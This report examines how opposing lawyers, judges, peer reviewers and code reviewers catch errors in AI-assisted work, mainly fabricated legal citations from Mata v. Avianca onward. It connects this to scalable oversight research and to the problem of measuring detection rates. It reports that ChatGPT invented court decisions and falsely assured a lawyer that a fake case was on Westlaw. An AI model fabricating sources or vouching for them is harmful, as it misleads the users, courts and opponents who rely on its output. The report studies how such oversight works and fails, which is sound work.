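# How opposing lawyers, peer reviewers and code reviewers check AI-generated work, and what this shows about scalable oversight

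## Background: three institutions that check work they did not produce

In March 2023 a lawyer for a man suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers looked the decisions up, could not find most of them, and told the court so two weeks later. Judge Castel then searched for the cases himself, failed to find several of them, and sanctioned the two lawyers responsible and their firm (*Mata v. Avianca*).

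A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or paper that does not exist, and language models have made them common. Avianca's lawyers found some through the ordinary work of defending a client, which includes reading the authorities the other side cites. Peer reviewers at scientific journals and code reviewers on software projects also check work they did not produce, and all three groups now receive work that AI wrote or helped to write. How well they catch its mistakes matters to judges and editors, and also to AI safety researchers, some of whom want to supervise capable AI in a similar way. They propose AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge.

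### How the checks work

In the United States and other common-law countries, a lawsuit is a contest between two sides before a neutral judge. Each side files papers that argue its position and cite earlier decisions in support, and the other side gets time to answer. In the federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper. The signature certifies that the lawyer has looked into the facts and the law. That lawyer is the producer, the person who submits the work and answers for it, whether or not AI wrote it. In the Avianca case, Peter LoDuca signed. His colleague Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, and LoDuca had read the text for style without opening any of the cases. Castel held both men responsible.

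The opposing lawyer reads the filing for weak points. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises fellow litigators to check that each cited case exists, then read it to see whether it contains the quoted words and supports the point. Finding an error helps the opposing side because the argument loses its support, the judge has reason to doubt the rest of the filing, and the court may order the filer's lawyers to pay for the hours spent checking. The opposing lawyer can go straight to the judge or first write to the filer to ask for a correction. Anyone who wants to move for sanctions under Rule 11 has to give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

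The judge decides what follows, from a corrected brief to a fine or the loss of the case. Judges can check citations too, as Castel did, but those with full dockets rely on the two sides to find each other's mistakes. The federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. The producer's own precautions can fail even at a rich and careful firm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints a letter in which Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, admitted to a bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion contained AI errors. The firm trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", but its citation check missed the errors, and the lawyers on the other side found them.

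Peer review starts when researchers send a manuscript to a journal or conference. An editor picks a few people who work on the same subject, often two or three, and asks each for a written report. These reviewers look for faults in method and reasoning, and judge whether the result is new and interesting enough to publish. Most work without pay or public credit, in time taken from their own research. They generally trust the data, and few rerun an analysis or look up every reference. The editor weighs the reports and decides whether to publish. If a reviewer spots a mistake, the researchers may get a chance to fix it. If the editor rejects the paper, they can try another journal, where new reviewers will usually start without the earlier reports. A mistake found after publication can lead to a correction or, if it undermines the paper, a retraction.

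In a software project, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read line by line before it joins the main version. Automated tests usually run first. Then one or more colleagues read the edits, comment on particular lines and ask for changes, and someone with authority over the project (often the same reviewer) accepts the result. If a reviewer catches an error, the author only has to revise the edits, but a missed error turns up later as a bug that somebody has to trace. Reviewers spend much of their effort working out what the change does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers named this as their main difficulty, and a study in which participation in review predicted the defects that appeared after release.

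These checkers differ greatly in how much they gain from finding an error. The other side in a lawsuit is an opposing party, someone who gains when the producer's work turns out to be wrong. Peer reviewers and code reviewers are sceptical reviewers, whom an editor or a colleague has asked to look for faults and who gain little or nothing by finding them. Some do have a stake in the work. A peer reviewer may have a competing paper, and a programmer who will have to maintain the code has a reason to keep bugs out of it. But neither is rewarded for finding the error itself, and a peer reviewer who approves a bad paper will seldom hear of it again. The opposing lawyer has a stronger motive, but she looks for errors that hurt her client and has no particular reason to point out one that helps.

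### Oversight that nobody designed

None of these three roles was created to check AI-generated work. The federal rule requiring lawyers to sign their filings, for example, dates from the 1930s. Opposing lawyers check each other's work to win, peer reviewers help editors choose what to publish, and code reviewers keep a shared program working. They catch AI's mistakes incidentally, when their usual work leads them to look where the mistakes are.

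Those habits developed in response to human mistakes. Before 2023, a lawyer reading an opponent's brief would have checked whether a cited decision supported the argument, but would hardly ever have needed to check whether it existed, because fabricated citations were, as Liu and colleagues put it, exceedingly rare before generative AI. Schwartz also assumed that the cases he cited existed. When he couldn't find the full text of one, he told Castel at the hearing, he guessed it was unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be made up." Barago now warns lawyers not to assume even that a case exists.

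AI has also changed how much work writing takes compared with checking. A chatbot can produce a page of plausible citations in seconds, but someone then has to look up each one. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than older ones did and drew them from less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify. Checkers can therefore have more work even if the share of false citations stays the same.

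### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to ways for people to supervise AI work that they could not fully check unaided. Researchers have defined it slightly differently, and Bodkin and colleagues quote two of the definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The definitions differ in whether people are short of time or ability. Recent work tends to combine the two. *LLM Wardens* (2026) refers to both the volume of output and the complexity of the tasks, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) refers to AI agents that act faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

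The shortage of time is already visible in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Their study examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. The share of pull requests that a second person reviewed held at roughly 80 per cent for those without detected AI use, and was usually somewhat lower for those with it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell much more, to 46 per cent of their early-2024 rate on changes without detected AI use and 36 per cent on changes with it.

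The fall is roughly what we would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. But comments measure attention, and AI may write code that needs fewer comments per line, so these figures do not establish that more bugs got through. They do suggest that a project can still require someone to review every change while reviewers look less carefully at each line.

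A shortage of ability is harder to see and probably harder to fix. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, and so cannot give the AI useful feedback. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a dependency trap. People want AI most in fields where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that judgement to know whether the AI can be trusted.

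Fabricated citations, which supply most of the evidence from courts, are almost entirely a problem of too little time to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can establish that a case does not exist. But a competent person may look carefully and still miss a subtle flaw in a proof or a misreading of a precedent. Success at catching fabricated citations is therefore weak evidence about how well a checker catches these harder errors. The older institutions are still worth studying because they have a record in ordinary use, which the newer proposals lack. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used a scalable oversight protocol in production.

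### Measuring a check

Suppose a batch of briefs contains 100 errors, and opposing lawyers and judges catch 30 of them. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of errors that a checker finds, here 30 per cent. In practice, only the 30 caught errors are recorded, and nobody knows the total. If the batch had contained 40 errors and the checkers had caught 30, the record would be the same, but the detection rate would be 75 per cent.

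A good checker catches most errors and raises few false alarms, meaning it rarely flags correct work as wrong. Someone who objected to every citation in the batch would catch all 100 errors but would also flag every correct citation. Producers would then waste time defending sound work, and judges and editors would learn to ignore the checker's objections.

The easiest evidence to find is a caught-case record, a collection of errors that somebody noticed. The best known for AI in court is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It held 1,455 decisions from many countries on 17 May 2026, and Charlotin states that he does not track fake citations more widely. An error enters the database only if someone notices and raises it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision.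 A lawyer who withdraws a brief after a phone call from the other side may never appear in it.

Even the caught cases are hard to count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three tallies for the United States in early June 2026. Charlotin had 1,058 cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797. Such records show what kinds of error occur, who noticed them and what the penalty was, but not what share of errors is caught. Growth in the tallies is also ambiguous. If the 30 caught errors became 60 the next year, lawyers might be making twice as many mistakes, or their opponents might have started looking for them.

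In an audit, someone searches work that has already passed a check, looking for errors the check missed. After the other side found AI errors in its work, Sullivan & Cromwell reread all its filings in the bankruptcy case. It reported no further AI errors, but it did find clerical slips in other papers and a citation that confused two legal provisions. Auditors miss errors too, so an audit can overstate the share of errors that the original checkers caught. In the invented batch, the checkers caught 30 errors and missed 70. An auditor who found 50 of those 70 would put the total at 80 and the detection rate at 37.5 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. She would also need to know about the 30 errors the checkers caught, and in peer review that information is mostly in confidential reports.

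A larger sample is also more likely to include a paper with an error. If a share *p* of papers contains an error, a random sample of *n* papers includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues work this out for audits that test whether staff understand their own AI-assisted work, but the same arithmetic applies here. For a 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure, a sample needs 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 per cent and 90 if it is 5 per cent. Estimating the failure rate with any precision takes a larger sample.

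In a planted-error experiment, researchers insert known errors into a piece of work and count how many the checkers find. This is the only one of these methods that starts with a known number of errors, so it measures the detection rate directly. It can also measure the rate of false alarms. The overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix of errors planted. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appellate briefs, with five kinds of error inserted, and gave it to AI systems that could search legal databases. One system, running OpenAI's GPT-5, caught every citation to a non-existent case but only 18.2 per cent of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

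The unaltered text can also mislead researchers. Liu and colleagues wanted clean material, so they used briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had much access to AI. The AI checker still found more than ten real citation errors that the original authors had missed, including a volume number printed as 216 instead of 276. An experimenter who assumed the briefs were correct would have counted these as false alarms. People who know they are in an experiment may also read more carefully than they would at work, and researchers can't use planted errors to measure how often real ones occur.

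## Court records: who notices fabricated citations

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and they needed earlier court decisions to support this.

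Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in New York's state courts. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. According to Castel's sanctions opinion, Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and it made them up. He only ever had summaries and excerpts. At the hearing he admitted that he had looked for one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, though it is unclear whether he looked before the brief was filed or some weeks later.

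LoDuca filed the brief on 1 March. Avianca's lawyers filed a five-page reply on 15 March. They named seven decisions that they could not find, and said that the few they had found did not support Mata's arguments. They had a strong reason to look, because Avianca might lose its motion if courts really had paused the time limit for suing a bankrupt airline.

Mata's lawyers did not withdraw any of the citations, and LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. After searching for the cases himself, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on vacation, and on 25 April he filed copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had made up. The *Varghese* opinion began with a claim over one passenger's death, then switched to a claim by another passenger who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called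 its legal analysis gibberish. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the opinion confirmed that it was not authentic. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases.

Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases were bogus. In June Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean in March or April. Avianca's lawyers had noticed the fakes within two weeks, but getting an admission took another ten weeks and a judge who could demand copies of the opinions.

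### What the counts include

Castel described the episode as unprecedented. Three years later, on 29 May 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,502 cases, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the figure at 2,334 on 23 November. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He leaves out decisions that mention AI use only in passing. He also normally requires a court's finding, but he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. An entry need not involve a penalty, and many from May 2025 record only a warning.

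Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses Charlotin's data, so its figures describe part of his record in more detail and are not a second count. She downloaded the US entries in October 2025, kept those in which a lawyer or paralegal was responsible, and read the court orders. That left 114 cases. The plaintiff's side had filed the faulty document in 64 and the defendant's in 35. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40 per cent had two to 25 lawyers. Small practices may well make more of these mistakes, since they have fewer people to check a draft, but Pfefferkorn had no figures on how many briefs they file.

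*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the University of New South Wales's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, is a separate collection of 520 cases found in official records from ten jurisdictions between January 2023 and September 2025. It uses a broader rule than Charlotin's, including any proceeding whose official record notes the suspected or confirmed use of generative AI to prepare material for a party. This brings in rambling or procedurally defective documents as well as false citations. The United States accounts for 319 of the cases and Australia for 87. Part of that gap is due to differences in public access. Anyone can look up most papers filed in the US federal courts, while many Australian courts publish only selected decisions and may keep filings private.

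An opposing lawyer can correctly report that a citation is wrong but be mistaken in blaming AI for it. In October 2026, Charlotin's file had 587 US entries involving lawyers, according to a count by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. In 321 of them, the column for the AI tool contains only the word "Implied", which suggests that the evidence for AI was indirect in more than half of these cases. The inference is usually safe, because people seldom invent a case with a full citation. But people have always garbled references, and in *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group* a paralegal turned out to have made the errors that looked like AI's.

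Most of the people in these records had no lawyer. Courts call them self-represented or pro se litigants or, in Britain, litigants in person. The British figure comes from a barrister's collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which also includes suspected and disputed cases.

| Record | Country | Self-represented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, counted by Vaquill in October 2026 | United States | 885 of 1,492 | 59% |
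| Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | United States | 160, against 114 involving lawyers | 58% |
| Lee, October 2026 | United Kingdom | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, to September 2025 | Australia | 68 of 87 | 78% |

Liu and colleagues point out that people without a lawyer have no subscription to the commercial databases and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, which would lead them to file more fakes. They may also get caught more often, because many of them face a company or a public body whose lawyers can look up every citation in minutes. When a lawyer files a fake against a self-represented opponent, the opponent has a motive to find it but lacks the tools, and the judge may be the only one in a position to notice. So the records may understate the lawyers' share of the fakes. Lee warns against using his percentages to compare how often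 each group errs.

### The opponent or the court

Avianca's lawyers noticed the fake citations before the judge did, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown showing how often opposing lawyers notice first. In Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, the opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified the errors, but she does not give separate counts. Warren (2025), in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, reports 22 US cases from about a month of summer 2025 and credits the discoveries to "courts or opposing parties". According to Vaquill, Charlotin's file has columns for the court, the party, the tool and the penalty, but none for who noticed the fakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* comes closest, with a remark that opposing counsel often point out the fakes and judges sometimes discover them.

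The missing figure would be useful because the opponent usually has to answer a filing before the judge rules on it. If the opponent answered and the judge was still the first to point out a fake citation, the opponent either missed it or kept quiet. Without a breakdown, individual cases can at least show how each kind of discovery happens.

In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a homeless man's barrister cited five cases that did not exist in a claim against the council. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and wrote to ask for copies. The claimant's lawyers dismissed the request, describing the problem as minor citation errors, and the council raised the matter with the judge. The barrister denied having used AI, but the High Court concluded that either her denial was untrue or she had deliberately included the fake citations.

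A similar but longer dispute took place in *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure case. The borrower's lawyer cited six non-existent cases in his opening appeal brief, and the lender's lawyers caught them. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he responded by blaming citation or formatting errors and citing more fake cases, then filed a reply brief that admitted "a serious error" but contained still more. In total, he cited 23 fake cases. Above the Law reports that he told the appeal judges about 90 per cent of his citations were accurate. The judges fined him $5,000.

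Several entries in Charlotin's database follow the same pattern. In *Garner v. Kadince*, in Utah, the opposing lawyers showed that a case called *Royer v. Nelson* existed only in ChatGPT's output. In *Versant Funding*, in Florida, the defendants' lawyers cited an invented decision as the controlling authority on a disputed point about legal privilege, and the plaintiff challenged it. When an argument depends this heavily on a fake case, an opponent has to look up the case to answer the argument, as also happened in *Mata*.

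Judges tend to find fakes while preparing to decide a case. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the court read the plaintiff's brief before oral argument and found at least three citations to cases that appeared to be fictitious and ten more that misrepresented the law. Judge Hector LaSalle asked the opposing lawyer, who represented the landowner, why he had not raised the problem. Judges also found the fakes in *Noland*, a California appeal in which the court denied the opposing side its legal fees (LawNext, *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025), and in *Withers*, where both sides had cited fakes (Clio, *AI Hallucinations in Court*).

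In the California pet custody case of Torres Campos and Munoz, neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge caught the fabricated citations. Munoz's side cited cases that did not exist, and Torres's lawyer repeated them in the order the judge had him draft to record the decision. The judge approved the order. Torres first argued on appeal that a decision based on fictitious cases could not stand. According to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026), the appeal court agreed that the trial court had erred but ruled that Torres had forfeited the complaint by "drafting and submitting the very order he now challenges".

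Torres had a strong motive to discredit those cases, since they supported a decision against him. His lawyer could have looked them up when the other side cited them, and again when he copied them into the order. A motive to find errors evidently does not guarantee that anyone will check. The appeal court wrote that both the judge and the parties must verify the citations in every order. Under that rule, none of them would be excused for assuming that someone else had checked.

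A fake citation is even harder to notice when little depends on it. Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative blog, quotes a New York judge named Cohen on a brief whose invented quotations "happened to be arguably correct statements of law". He observed that opposing lawyers and courts will often have no reason to question a fake case that supports an uncontroversial statement. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) makes the same point about citations on side issues, which lawyers include out of habit and opponents rarely look up.

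It is partly true that these fakes do little damage, because the law would be the same without them. An opposing lawyer will tend to find the errors that could change the result of a case and pass over those that could not. This may protect the outcome tolerably well, although Torres Campos and Munoz is a clear exception. But it is a poor way to find out how often a producer's work contains invented material, because the records built from it will contain too few of the harmless fakes.

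### Dividing by the number of filings

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 documented US cases of hallucination with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023. It finds one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002 per cent.

Clio's figure is the rate of recorded discoveries per lawsuit, not a detection rate. It equals the share of lawsuits that contain a fabricated citation multiplied by the share of those lawsuits that end up in Charlotin's database. The figure is equally consistent with one lawsuit in 41,000 containing a fabricated citation, if every such lawsuit reached the database, and with one in 410, if only one in a hundred did.

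Clio acknowledges that the count covers only hallucinations that somebody caught, and that the 40 million include all the cases in which nobody used AI. Excluding those cases would give a better idea of how risky AI drafting is, but it still would not produce a detection rate.

Even *d* is lower than the checkers' detection rate, because somebody can notice a fake without it becoming public. The UNSW researchers note that court staff, judges or opponents may raise the problem early and settle it before the hearing, the final decision may not mention it, or the court may not publish the decision. Whether a discovery becomes public can also depend on what the filer does when the other side writes to complain. Sullivan & Cromwell itself wrote to the judge, but in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, as Barago describes it, the lawyer did not correct the errors after an opponent pointed them out,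 so the opponent might have to tell the judge.

Drawing on his data, Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His numbers support this for cases that courts have dealt with. He may have meant fabricated citations in general, in which case the conclusion holds only if most of them are caught, and his database doesn't show whether they are.

The recent trend has the same weakness. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth, and he credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the models people were using up to late 2025. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from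 the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or attached to the wrong case. The share fell to 1.23 per cent with a GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1.

Those models predate the decline, so the experiment does not contradict Charlotin's explanation, but it does show how much can depend on the producer's checking. If citation errors were independent, a brief with 15 unchecked citations would have about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one bad one at GPT-5.1's rate. More careful lawyers could therefore bring the count down even if the models did not improve. The count could also fall if judges have grown used to fake cases and no longer write about them at length, since Charlotin leaves out passing references. The counts for the latest quarters will probably also rise somewhat as he learns of more decisions.

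### Real cases, wrongly described

The records are also biased towards the errors that are easiest to prove. A lawyer who looks up a fabricated citation finds either nothing or a different case, and a judge who repeats the search will get the same result. The citation for *Varghese*, for instance, leads to an unrelated decision, *J.D. v. Azar*.

A real case that the producer has misdescribed passes that test. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania defamation suit in which the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must identify the precise defamatory words and where they came from. The citation leads to a real case, but the opinion contains nothing about identifying the speaker's words. To discover this, someone has to read the opinion, understand what it decided and compare that with the brief. Altered quotations are easier to catch than misdescribed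 cases but harder than invented ones. A text search will expose an altered quotation if the checker has the full opinion, but a reader who only skims the opinion can easily miss a changed word or two.

Judges sometimes catch fabricated citations by luck. In *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, an Israeli case that Charlotin lists, the plaintiffs quoted from an earlier judgment by the judge hearing their request, who had more reason to be suspicious than another judge would have had. She found that the judgment did not contain the quotation or deal with the legal question at all.

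Misdescription is also harder to prove once noticed. Lawyers are supposed to read precedents in their client's favour, and two competent people can disagree about how far a decision reaches. A judge who thinks a lawyer has stretched a case too far can simply reject the argument, and often nobody will ask whether AI was involved. Castel quotes an earlier ruling that merely incorrect legal statements do not justify sanctions under Rule 11. That ruling did not prevent sanctions for the invented opinions, because a fake opinion is not existing law. Courts therefore have more occasion to write a decision that ends up in a database when a cited case is fake than when it is real but misused.

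A reader who goes on to read everything can find many misdescribed cases. In the New York appeal before Judge LaSalle, the court found ten misrepresentations of the law alongside the three apparent fakes. For *Mata*, Charlotin lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. Both briefs contained invented cases, which give a reader good reason to distrust the rest of the document. If better models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, opponents and judges will lose that warning.

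## Court records: what rewards and duties make opposing lawyers check

In the United States, a lawyer's client normally pays for the time she spends looking up an opponent's citations, because each side bears its own legal costs, win or lose. Software such as Westlaw's Quick Check, which lists the authorities in any brief she uploads, can shorten the work. But as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to "Cite-Check … the Cases Cited by the Other Side"* points out, she still has to examine every error the tool reports, and she may have to write an extra filing to tell the court about the real ones. Whether she does this depends partly on what her client can expect to gain.

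### Winning the case

The most a client can gain from an opponent's fake citations is to win the case. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), a New York trademark suit, Judge Failla ruled that the defendant Affable Avenue lost by default because of its lawyer's fake citations. In June 2025 the lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief that cited at least 13 non-existent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman replied that he had given up a legal database because it cost too much. He promised corrections without giving a date and asked MacMull to check the new version.

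MacMull refused, and on 26 June he wrote to Judge Failla. Feldman's response to her contained a false quotation from *Mata*, and his next brief cited another non-existent case, which MacMull also caught. Failla entered the default judgment in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable may now have to sue Feldman for malpractice to recover its losses.

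The plaintiffs gained most from this, although MacMull reported the errors and his client, like Affable, was a defendant. MacMull got permission to claim his fees from Feldman. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. This is almost certainly the same case, because the judge had already imposed "case-terminating sanctions", the phrase Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) used for Failla's February order. If so, MacMull waited about 16 months for an order to pay him.

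Failla does not explain why MacMull read a co-defendant's brief so closely. He had filed his own motion against the same complaint on the same day, so he may have wanted to compare the arguments, or feared that a bad brief would discredit his own. He also told Feldman that he would be ethically obliged to report the errors if Feldman did not. The wish to beat an opponent does not explain this discovery very well.

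The gain is usually smaller. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a California case that Barago describes, the judge let the defendant refile its motion without the fake cases but barred it from replacing them with new authority or arguments. Alabama's Supreme Court went further in *Ibach v. Stewart* and dismissed an appeal because of its extensive hallucinations, according to NYSBA.

### Fee awards

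Courts can also order the filer's lawyers to repay what the other side spent. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that the biggest awards came once opposing lawyers realized they could ask for this. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* includes several of the awards below. For *Whiting*, which covered three appeals, the table uses the exact figure from the law firm Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, though UIC puts the fees above $30,000.

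| Case | Court | Fees awarded to the other side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal, Oregon | $94,704 | Vaquill |
| *ByoPlanet v. Gilstrap* | Federal, Florida | More than $85,000 | UIC Law Library |
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* | State, Illinois | $59,500 | Bloomberg Government |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* | Federal, Alabama | More than $55,000 | UIC Law Library |
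| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Federal, Alabama | More than $47,000 | UIC Law Library |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | Federal, New York | Nearly $39,000 | Law360 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Federal appeals, Sixth Circuit | $26,315 | Dinsmore |
| *Williams v. Honl* | State appeals, Oregon | Just over $8,000 | Barago |
| *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect* | State, New York | $8,000 | NYSBA |

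In *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 non-existent cases. The defendants repeatedly pointed out the fake citations, then asked for sanctions. The court dismissed the claims against them and awarded them fees, which according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) covered their work on both the main motion and the sanctions. The court also fined one of the plaintiffs' lawyers $15,500. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier", the ABA Journal reported, so it is a poor guide to what a lawyer can normally expect.

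Some accounts give a far higher record, but it is unclear how much of that sum was related to fake citations. An Arkansas judge ordered a lawyer, Tony Pirani, and his firm to pay $1,578,172 in additional fees, which the online tracker Legal AI Governance lists as the largest known AI-hallucination sanction in the country. Law Firm Newswire's *Federal Judge Orders Additional $1.6 Million in Fees in RICO Case* (2025), the winning side's press release, describes a racketeering suit that had already ended in a judgment of more than $11 million, and federal racketeering law entitles a successful plaintiff to legal fees anyway. Pirani did admit using AI, and the judge wanted to deter others from using it uncritically.

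Even a large fee award only repays a lawyer for her work, and only when she finds something. Suppose one brief in 50 contains a fake and each check takes an hour. Opposing lawyers would then spend an average of 50 hours for each fake they found. The court might repay one of those hours, plus the later work of proving the problem and asking for sanctions. Fee awards therefore encourage a lawyer to pursue a fake she has already noticed more than they encourage her to start looking. Fines help her even less, because the money goes elsewhere. Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay $10,500 to a state fund for protecting clients.

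### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two California properties over wages and commissions, and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors. He filed the enhanced versions without reading them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. A few of the cases did not exist. Most were real but did not contain the quoted words, and many did not support his points. For example, he quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated motions for summary judgment, which the decision never mentions.

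The defendants' lawyer, Michael Yadegari, apparently noticed none of this, although he had an unusually personal reason to check. Mostafavi had accused him of lying about a road accident to get the trial postponed, and cited a case called *Goldstine* in which a court had supposedly punished similar behaviour. *Goldstine* also appears to be fabricated, but Yadegari's clients could win without anyone looking it up. A California Supreme Court decision already ruled out Mostafavi's argument that the trial judge could not consider a second motion, and the judges rejected the rest of the appeal on its merits too.

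The court fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court. It called this a conservative sum, given his remorse and his statement that he had not meant to mislead anyone. The defendants asked for all their legal fees, but the court awarded them none. The judges wrote that the defendants had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order. The defendants had also failed to file a declaration of their fees.

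Commentators have focused on the failure to notice the fakes. Bob Ambrogi, who writes the legal technology blog LawSites, thought this might be the first decision to address whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fakes. In Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025), the lawyer Joe Stephens calls checking "a form of financial self-defense". His advice is sensible, but the ruling supports it less firmly than he suggests. The judges explain the refusal in three sentences and never mention a duty, and the missing declaration might have defeated the request even if Yadegari had caught every fake.

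### Is there a duty to check the other side?

A Texas judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, had raised the question about seven weeks before *Noland*, in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*. The only real case in a lawyer's brief against the city was one the city had supplied. The judge wrote that the city could have pointed out the fakes in its reply. She did not think the city should be sanctioned for failing to do so, but she expected all parties to report such errors in future. A federal judge in Mississippi repeated her warning in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*.

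In *Nuvola v. Wright*, Judge Laurie Miller of Minnesota discovered fake cases in a brief after the hearing, when she looked up the main authorities herself. The opposing lawyer admitted he had not reviewed the cases in the brief he was answering. Miller wrote in November 2025 that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense", and that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations. But she did not sanction the opposing lawyer, because he had cited no fake cases himself.

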